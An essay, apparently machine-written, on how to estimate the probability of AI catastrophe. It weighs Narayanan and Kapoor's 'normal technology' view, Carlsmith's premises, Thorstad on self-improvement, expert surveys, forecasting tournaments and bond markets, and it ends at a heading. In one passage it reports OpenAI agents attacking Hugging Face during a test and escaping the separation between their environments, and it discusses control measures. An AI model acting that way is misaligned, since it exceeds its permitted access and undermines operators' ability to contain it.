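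Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to expect them to be near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had misunderstood what they mean by human ability, which includes the tools people use, among them AI. Better AI therefore raises human ability too. This makes their prediction harder to refute, because the result depends on which tools the people are allowed. Their prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that out-argued skilled debaters would count only partly against it, since someone who changes her mind in a debate has not acted against her own interests.

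Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control an AI system without first giving it the right goals. Operators can limit what it can access, monitor it and prepare to recover from failures, so that harm requires several defences to fail. The pair write that this sort of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

The evidence from 2026 supports their view most strongly on adoption. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools have increased the amount of code written far more than the amount of software released or used. The year's advances in mathematics do not refute their forecast, because it concerns the effects of AI, not its abilities. They say a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

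The Hugging Face attack is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. They hold that risks arise from deploying AI, not from developing it, so society has time to prepare. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before any customer had decided to adopt them. If the test counts as deployment, then the slow spread of AI through the economy offers little protection against the risk. The agents also got around the separation between their environments at one of the companies best placed to maintain it. Control was harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, but people did regain it, and the resilience the two recommend is largely the ability to do that.

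*AI as Normal Technology* gives less support to a low probability of catastrophe *from superintelligence* than it seems to. It treats superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", so it mostly disputes that anyone will build one and does not show that one would be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they do not know what comes after the world they describe.

They expect that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". That matters for anyone who wants to turn their view into a number. Suppose a reader is 80% sure they are right and thinks the risk of catastrophe would then be 1%. If she puts it at 30% in case they are wrong, her overall estimate is

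0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068,

or 6.8%. Nearly all of it comes from the worldview she considers unlikely. To get below 2%, she would have to be about 97% sure that they are right.

### Doubts about rapid self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about recursive self-improvement, because they think the obstacles outside an AI system would remain however well it redesigned itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) questions whether the redesign would go as quickly as Good imagined, and criticises the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

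This requires extraordinary growth. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold at 2% a year, and 20 years even if it doubled every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad replies that rapid growth usually levels off. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population, which was then growing at an accelerating rate, would become infinite by 2026.

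He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as fish in a pond that no one restocks take longer and longer to catch once the careless ones are gone. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014 only because companies greatly increased their research spending as the productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen.

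Thorstad concludes that people should give an intelligence explosion a low credence until its defenders produce much stronger evidence. He appeals to the burden of proof, but he also thinks the claim starts with a low probability because growth of this kind rarely lasts.

His evidence shows that each improvement tends to need more research than the last. Progress could still speed up, depending on how much each improvement adds to the AI's ability to do research. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one needs twice as much research as the one before. If every improvement also triples the amount of research the AI can do in a month, the next two take 8 months and about 5 months, and the pace keeps increasing. If instead the research needed triples each time and the AI's monthly output only doubles, the next two take 18 and 27 months.

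The figures for chips give a rough measure of how demanding this condition is. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, there were about 21 doublings. An eighteenfold rise in the research needed over that period means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. An AI that could do over 14% more chip research with each doubling would therefore have sped up the process. But twice the hardware does not make a system twice as intelligent. *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum outline of Thorstad's paper, includes his reply to Bostrom that hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence over the past fifty years. Running experiments and building factories also take time, however capable the researchers are.

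Epoch's index of general AI capability has risen in a nearly straight line since reasoning models arrived, so the record up to 2026 fits neither an explosion nor a slowdown. But this trend can't show what would happen if AI systems took over most of the research behind it.

A slower process could still be dangerous. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers who criticise the idea, accepts that the most extreme versions are highly improbable but says it is credible that self-improvement could change what AI systems can do, in ways that matter for safety, within a short time. Carlsmith's six premises do not mention self-improvement, so someone could accept everything Thorstad says and still accept Carlsmith's 5%. A system could also greatly outperform the best humans without being as far above them as they are above mice.

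### What goes wrong in chains and lists

Estimates like Carlsmith's can come out too low because they multiply the probabilities of many premises. People hesitate to call any claim about the future more than 90% likely. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, but splitting each premise in two and giving every half 90% lowers the result to 28% without any new evidence. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

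A chain can also understate the risk if its author forgets to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose control of AI is either difficult or easy, with equal probability, and a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail. Each fails 90% of the time if control is difficult and 10% of the time if it is easy. Taken separately, each has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives 25%. The correct answer is

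0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

Once the first safeguard has failed, control is probably difficult, so the second is 82% likely to fail too. Carlsmith used the right method, asking how likely each premise was given the ones before it, but he acknowledged that people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if those earlier premises were true.

Finally, a chain of premises covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases in which AI systems seize power without all six premises being true, and he left out catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking, such as those caused by people misusing AI. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also objects to Carlsmith's framing, which asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur. The reviewer would rather ask what it would take to reach a state in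 which one is extremely unlikely, and he suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads people to underestimate the risk.

An estimate that starts from the conditions for safety can just as easily put the risk too high. If humanity needs five things to go right, and each has an independent 80% chance, it has only a 33% chance of survival. This calculation relies on the unstated assumption that there is only one route to safety, but perhaps any two of the five would be enough, or people could repair one failure before the next.

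Adding up the chances of separate routes to catastrophe can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe through a bioweapon, 20% through a cyberattack and 20% through a military coup. The sum is 60%, but it counts futures with more than one of these catastrophes more than once. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. If all three happen in exactly the same futures, those in which a hostile system escapes control, the chance is 20%.

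Carlsmith tried to check his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. The match is weak support, since he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones and was used to thinking in terms of six premises. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepted that chains of premises can mislead but pointed out that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. The premises are worth keeping for that reason, and because they let two people with different totals find the step they disagree about.

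Estimates of a utopian outcome need the same care. Suppose someone gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving, then a 60% chance of staying under control, a 50% chance of benefiting nearly everyone and a 30% chance of ending war. Multiplying these gives about 7%. But if people can control a system, they may also be able to share its benefits, in which case the third figure should be higher. Lasting peace might also come about without superintelligence.

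### The average risk and the typical risk

People are usually unsure about the probabilities in a chain, too. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that this makes the danger much smaller than most estimates suggest. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises. He then simulated 5,000 worlds, each time picking one person's answer for each premise at random and multiplying the answers together. In about half of these worlds, the risk of catastrophe was below 3%. His headline figure was 1.6%, although the average answers for the six premises multiply to 18.7%.

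As a simpler example, suppose a catastrophe requires four independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four probabilities then have 16 equally likely combinations.

| Steps with a probability of 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| One | 4 | 0.09% |
| Two | 6 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4 | 7.29% |
| Four | 1 | 65.61% |

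The median of the 16 combinations is 0.81%, and the mean is 6.25%, almost eight times as high. The steps are multiplied together, so if one is at 10%, the total can't exceed 10%, however likely the others are. Most combinations therefore give a fairly low risk, and one with a very high risk accounts for about two-thirds of the mean.

Bates is right that the typical combination carries a low risk. But someone estimating the likelihood of the catastrophe does not know which combination is the real one, so she has to use the mean risk across all of them, weighting each by its probability.

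If the example applied to 1,600 planets, 100 for each combination, a catastrophe would happen on about 66 of the 100 planets where all four steps are at 90%, about 29 of the 400 where three are, and about 5 of the remaining 1,100. The total is about 100 planets, or 6.25%. If an insurer sold each planet a policy that pays $100 in a catastrophe and used the median to set the price at 81 cents, she would take in $1,296 and pay out about $10,000. Nobody on a given planet knows which kind it is, so the fair price for any one policy is $6.25. The same reasoning gives the fair price of a single bet, so it applies even though humanity has only one planet.

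Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. He applies it to odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). In the example with the 16 combinations, this average is about 0.9%, which is close to the median and far too low a price for the insurance. Some forecasters do use it to combine several people's opinions about one event, but that is a different task from working out what follows from one's own uncertainty. Bates gives the simple average of the risk as "perhaps around 15%" and warns readers not to rely on any single summary figure.

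His method also assumes that the answers to different questions are unrelated. It might combine one person's view that alignment is easy with another's that a misaligned system would be impossible to contain, though the same facts about AI could make both problems easy or both hard. In the example, suppose the four steps are equally likely to be all at 10% or all at 90%. The mean is then 32.8%, more than five times as high as before. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated in this way.

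His practical advice is easier to accept. He wants more research into whether the real world is high-risk or low-risk, especially into whether people could contain a system that tried to disempower them. In the example with independent steps, learning that one step has a probability of 10% would lower the credence in catastrophe from 6.25% to 1.25%, and learning that the step has a probability of 90% would raise the credence to 11.25%.

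## What experts, forecasters and markets expect

Few people who estimate the risk from AI have written out their premises as Carlsmith did. Surveys collect such estimates from hundreds or thousands of people, usually without their reasons. They are good for showing how much opinions differ, as long as the reader checks who answered and what event the question described.

### An early survey with five outcomes

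*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers of 170 people surveyed in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would one day exist. Such a machine could fall far short of superintelligence. Each person then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

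The respondents came from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. The table shows each group's mean probabilities in per cent, with the number of people in brackets.

| Group | Extremely good | Fairly good | Roughly neutral | Fairly bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
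|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference (43) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI conferences (72) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek association (26) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most cited authors (29) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All (170) | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Müller and Bostrom summarised the replies to their survey as a chance of about one in three that the outcome of superintelligence would be bad or extremely bad. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. The most cited authors surveyed put that chance at 21%.

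The AGI group gave more than half of its probability to the two extreme outcomes, while the most cited authors gave them 28%. One reason may be that the groups were imagining machines of different ability. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most cited authors. Someone who expects superintelligence to follow soon has more reason to expect an extreme outcome of either kind.

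### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers a similar question in four surveys since 2016. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence is stricter, because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of an "extremely good" outcome and human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" one. An extremely good outcome need not be utopian, since flourishing could grow rapidly in a world that still had wars.

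*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in the first survey were 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull far above the median, so the survey's 5% doesn't show that researchers were less worried than the people Müller and Bostrom asked.

The third survey, in autumn 2023, reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Still, 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

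The answers also depended on the wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents were randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction. Those given the most general question estimated the chance that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. Their median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Another version covered only cases in which this happens because people cannot control advanced AI, and its median was 10%.

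These results cannot both be right. Every catastrophe caused by a loss of control over AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the narrower event should be at most as likely as the broader one, yet its median was twice as high. The forecasters made the same kind of error when they rated a Soviet invasion followed by a diplomatic break as more likely than a diplomatic break alone. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

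The remaining version limited the general question to the next hundred years, and the median answer was again 5%. AI Impacts infers that the typical researcher puts the risk over all time at 5% or more, since it can't be lower than the risk over one century. This inference is reasonable, but it shows only that the typical answer is at least a few per cent. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

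Wording had an even larger effect on dates. In 2023 researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation by 2116. Yet a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

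### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the survey's method and main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

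On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. When AI Impacts combined all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If two or three in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median of the combined answers would have fallen below 10%.

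The spread of the estimates is more informative than the median. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, according to the survey results that the writer Richard Hanania reproduces in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He concludes that non-experts cannot simply defer to the field, because it "can't agree on anything". This is slightly overstated. The researchers disagree enormously about the size of the risk, but about half of them independently gave an answer of 10% or more, which would be hard to explain if nearly everyone in the field considered the danger absurd.

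People often shorten the survey's result to a 10% chance of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, says that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The survey question also covers permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so it is close to the definition of a catastrophic outcome used here. But the question doesn't assume that anyone builds superintelligence, so a researcher who doubts that anyone will may think superintelligence much more dangerous than her answer suggests.

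The survey also asked about worry, which is different from probability. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of the researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another study, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could describe their main concern in their own words and only 3% named existential risk. Someone could believe in a 10% risk of extinction and still name deepfakes as their main concern, because deepfakes already exist.

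*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general question about this risk. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. These answers don't add 241 independent opinions to the surveys, because the models had probably learned from texts that reported those surveys, and their developers had trained them to answer sensitive questions in certain ways.

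### Other groups and lower bars

The audience at a public Harvard University event gave much higher answers than the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% before the event, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. People already worried about AI were more likely to come. The organisers had also added a remark about AI development going ahead unimpeded, which would exclude futures where governments stop it.

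Some of the most alarming figures come from setting a much lower bar for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, saw one another's reasoning and then revised their ratings. They rated 24 risks, including cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and thought 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The study counted any event with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so Hurricane Katrina would have qualified.

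The experts estimated 18 risks separately and gave no single figure for AI as a whole, but NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presents this result as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI, next to Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). They are far from independent, because one cyberattack could count under several headings, so nobody can calculate the overall probability from the separate estimates. When the experts assumed practical safeguards, only five of the risks stayed above 10%.

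Other polls report the share of people who chose each answer, not the probability of each outcome. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about the long-run effect of AI on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article about the poll, reports that 48.5% expected a good or very good effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. If every researcher had believed in a 40% chance of disaster and a 60% chance of success, all of them could have answered "good", and the results would not have shown their concern about disaster.

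### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People answering surveys rarely hear from anyone who disagrees with them. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether argument would bring people's views closer together. It recruited 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

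The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams. Finally, they read what another team had written. They could earn money for accurate near-term forecasts and for persuasive explanations. Because the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay out, they also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' long-run forecasts.

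The table gives the final medians for 2100. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and a catastrophe meant that at least 10% of humanity died within five years.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as close to 3%, but that was only the experts' estimate. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and payments for persuading others. This is surprising, because learning that equally careful people disagree with you is usually some reason to move towards their view. But each group could dismiss the other's view. A superforecaster might think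 that people choose to study AI risk because they already fear it, and an expert might think that a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting a technology with no precedent.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent about eight weeks on the question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. For a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was about 40% and the sceptics' about 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether powerful AI would change the world this century.

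These figures exclude a world where everyone survives under the permanent control of machines, unless the question explicitly includes it. The tournament's definition of extinction certainly excluded it. The figures are also unconditional, and a reader of Hanania's article points out that some low forecasts may assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Forecasts that assume this are not an argument against a ban or restrictions.

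The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the panel's median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which is a large effect but well short of either extreme. The panel disagreed about narrower questions too. A quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

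In late spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, treats the institute's polls as the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill everyone. The article's answer was "probably not", though it considered the odds worryingly high. The institute asked a different question, since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

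### Personal estimates in 2026

Several researchers gave their own estimates in September and October 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collects three of these estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), including one from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving gives his estimate in his own words in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times Australia, reports what Hinton told the BBC. Chivers quotes Christiano in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The table also includes an older estimate by Amodei, which Scher and colleagues cite.

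| Person | Estimate | Event | Time span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | "We all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
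| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | None given |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | The very near term |

Averaging this column would be a mistake. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, while Williams's 70% in three years is about 33% a year. Irving's 50% cannot be converted to a yearly risk because he might expect the danger in five years or in fifty. Williams's figure also applies only if governments do not act. If he thought there was a 50% chance that they would, and that acting would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35%.

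Amodei's event could include a disaster that civilisation recovers from, and Christiano's could happen without any deaths. Hinton added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", so his 10% is less a measurement than a way of saying that the danger isn't negligible. Hopeful forecasts are common, but probabilities for an extremely good outcome are much harder to find. The best source is still the five-outcome surveys, which suggest that researchers give such an outcome a probability of the same order as that of a catastrophe, or higher.

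### What interest rates should show

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have more reason than survey respondents to forecast carefully. Cowen relies on this difference when he asks why people who expect disaster don't bet against the stock market. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish apply the same idea to interest rates in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They argue that investors who expected either explosive growth or extinction would drive up the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

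People save in order to have more money later. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little need to save, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. Both would rather spend now. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, borrowers have to offer a higher rate. The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg + δ.

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, and g is the yearly growth of people's consumption. Impatience, ρ, is how much people prefer a pleasure this year to the same pleasure next year. The parameter γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Economists also call it aversion to inequality over time, because people with a high γ dislike being poor in one year and rich in another.

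Suppose a woman considers lending a dollar for a year. She wants interest of ρ as compensation for waiting. If she will be richer by a fraction g next year, each dollar she gets back will be worth about a fraction γg less to her, so she wants γg more in interest. She also wants δ more to cover the chance δ that she will not be alive to collect. When these numbers are small, she is willing to lend if the interest rate is at least about ρ + γg + δ.

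With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone became certain of 20% growth, the top of the range in Amodei's essays, the rate would rise to 21%. If growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 13%. If investors saw only a 10% chance of 20% growth and otherwise expected 2%, the rate would still rise to a little under 5%.

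Rates on long-term bonds are the most informative, because a thirty-year bond bought today will still have twenty years to run if superintelligence arrives in 2036. Chow and colleagues found that, across countries, higher expected growth is associated with higher long-term real rates. In a first version of the argument, in January 2023, they concluded that market prices implied a very low probability of transformative AI within about ten years.

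The real yield on thirty-year American government bonds was then roughly 1.5%, and by 2025 it was roughly 2.5%. If every investor shared Hubinger's estimate, yields would rise by about that one percentage point. But heavier government borrowing or tighter central-bank policy could also explain the increase, and companies that borrow to build data centres raise interest rates whether or not they expect the world to end.

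If γ is 1 in the formula, eight extra percentage points of growth raise the interest rate as much as an extra 8% yearly risk of extinction would. A sharp rise in interest rates might therefore show that investors expected something extreme, but not whether they expected it to be wonderful or fatal.

### Bond prices after new models

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for such effects more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which examined US bond yields around the release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, they fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. The declines were large, especially for longer-term bonds.

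Using a model like the one above, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls as a sign that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or came to see extinction or a world without scarcity as less likely. They found no evidence that greater uncertainty about growth caused the falls.

This is evidence against the idea that every release convinced investors that superintelligence was near. It is much weaker evidence about how likely investors already thought the extremes were, because prices react only to surprises. A good model can lower yields if investors had expected a better one. The study also covers few releases, and other events also move bond prices in the weeks after each one. Its sample ends before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and the mathematical results of 2026, so it can't show how investors responded to either.

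### Why prices might miss extinction

Investors have little to gain from being right about extinction. If they make an ordinary bet on it, nobody will be left to pay the winner. A loan is a better way to bet, but the only reward is what the borrower buys before extinction. Suppose a woman expects humanity to die out in ten years and borrows $100,000 for thirty years at a real interest rate of 2.5%. If she is right, she pays about $25,000 in interest and never repays the loan, but if she is wrong, she still owes $100,000. Few banks would lend her much more than her house is worth, so even thousands of people who agreed with her could hardly move a market worth tens of trillions of dollars.

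She could also profit by betting that bond prices will fall and collecting when other investors become as worried as she is. But they must become worried while there is still time to spend the money. If the danger arrives without a long period of growing alarm, the bet fails even though she was right.

Expectations of less extreme outcomes can also obscure what real interest rates show about AI. A worker who expects AI to cut her income by 5% next year has a strong reason to save. For her, γg is −5%, so with the same ρ as before she would accept a real rate of −4%. If many savers fear for their jobs while a few expect extinction or enormous wealth, the two effects may cancel out, leaving the rate near its usual level even though almost everyone expects major change.

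Many of the risks people believe in are too small to show up in bond prices. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100, which is about 0.04% a year and would raise the interest rate by about 0.04 percentage points. The superforecasters' 0.38% would raise it by about 0.005 points. Bond yields often move by more than that in a single day, so they would look almost the same whether investors fully accepted either group's estimate or had never considered the question. Interest rates are a better test of the claim that extinction or explosive growth is likely within a few years, because that expectation would raise them by whole percentage points.

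## Whether these probabilities can be trusted and acted on

Governments have to decide how strictly to regulate AI, although neither debate nor bond prices have shown which estimate of the risk is right. Some writers think governments should ignore such estimates when making that decision.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept forecasts of extinction as academic work but not as a basis for policy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept. A company barred from publishing its models openly, for example, could ask where an estimated 10% risk of extinction came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody could give it a good answer.

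### What an estimate could rest on

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough to set a price. People have proposed estimating the risk of extinction from AI by looking at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people would build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

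With a good theory, people can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, such as an asteroid wiping out humanity. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much rarer larger ones are. They use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory, because the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. Carlsmith breaks his estimate into six premises, but the probability he gives each one is still a judgement.

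Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the remaining estimates are guesses, and note how widely they vary. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it is indistinguishable from zero on a graph. An ordinary person could have thought of most of the reasons participants wrote down. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

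### Scoring forecasts of rare events

People often trust a forecaster who does not explain herself if she has been right before. Tournaments measure this with a scoring rule. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − o)².

Under the *Brier score*, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't, and closer to zero is better.

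Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 if she says 70% and a worse score of 0.25 if she says 90%. The rules differ most at the extremes. The penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens is one point under the Brier score but infinite under the logarithmic score.

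Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that neither rule can detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events. Two forecasters, F and G, each know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but G's forecasts are wrong for only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point.

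Under the Brier score, G's average disadvantage on the affected events is about ε²/3, where ε is her minimum of 1%. Only a share ε of all events are affected, so her average disadvantage over all events is about ε³/3, or 0.0000003 points per forecast. Chance moves the scores by far more than that, so the two would have to make about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F comes out ahead. G's penalty is a little larger under the logarithmic score, so about a hundred million forecasts would be enough.

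These totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores differently. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. F and G disagree about only 1,000 of these, the events with a true probability below 1%. About five of the 1,000 will happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. A tournament that asked only about rare events could show that G exaggerates with about a thousand questions. It would need fewer to catch someone who exaggerated more. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 500 one-in-a-million events, she would expect five to happen, but almost certainly none would.

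So researchers could detect a general habit of overestimating rare events, though it would take a lot of work. But they could not ask a thousand questions about events similar to extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who has called many elections correctly. That record would be no reason to believe her if she then announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

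They also suspect the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in some circles a high estimate is a sign of belonging. They add that the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to choose a figure near the top of their range. Someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four figures. But the mean is also the right figure for making decisions, as it was for the insurer who covered 1,600 planets.

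### Numbers and words

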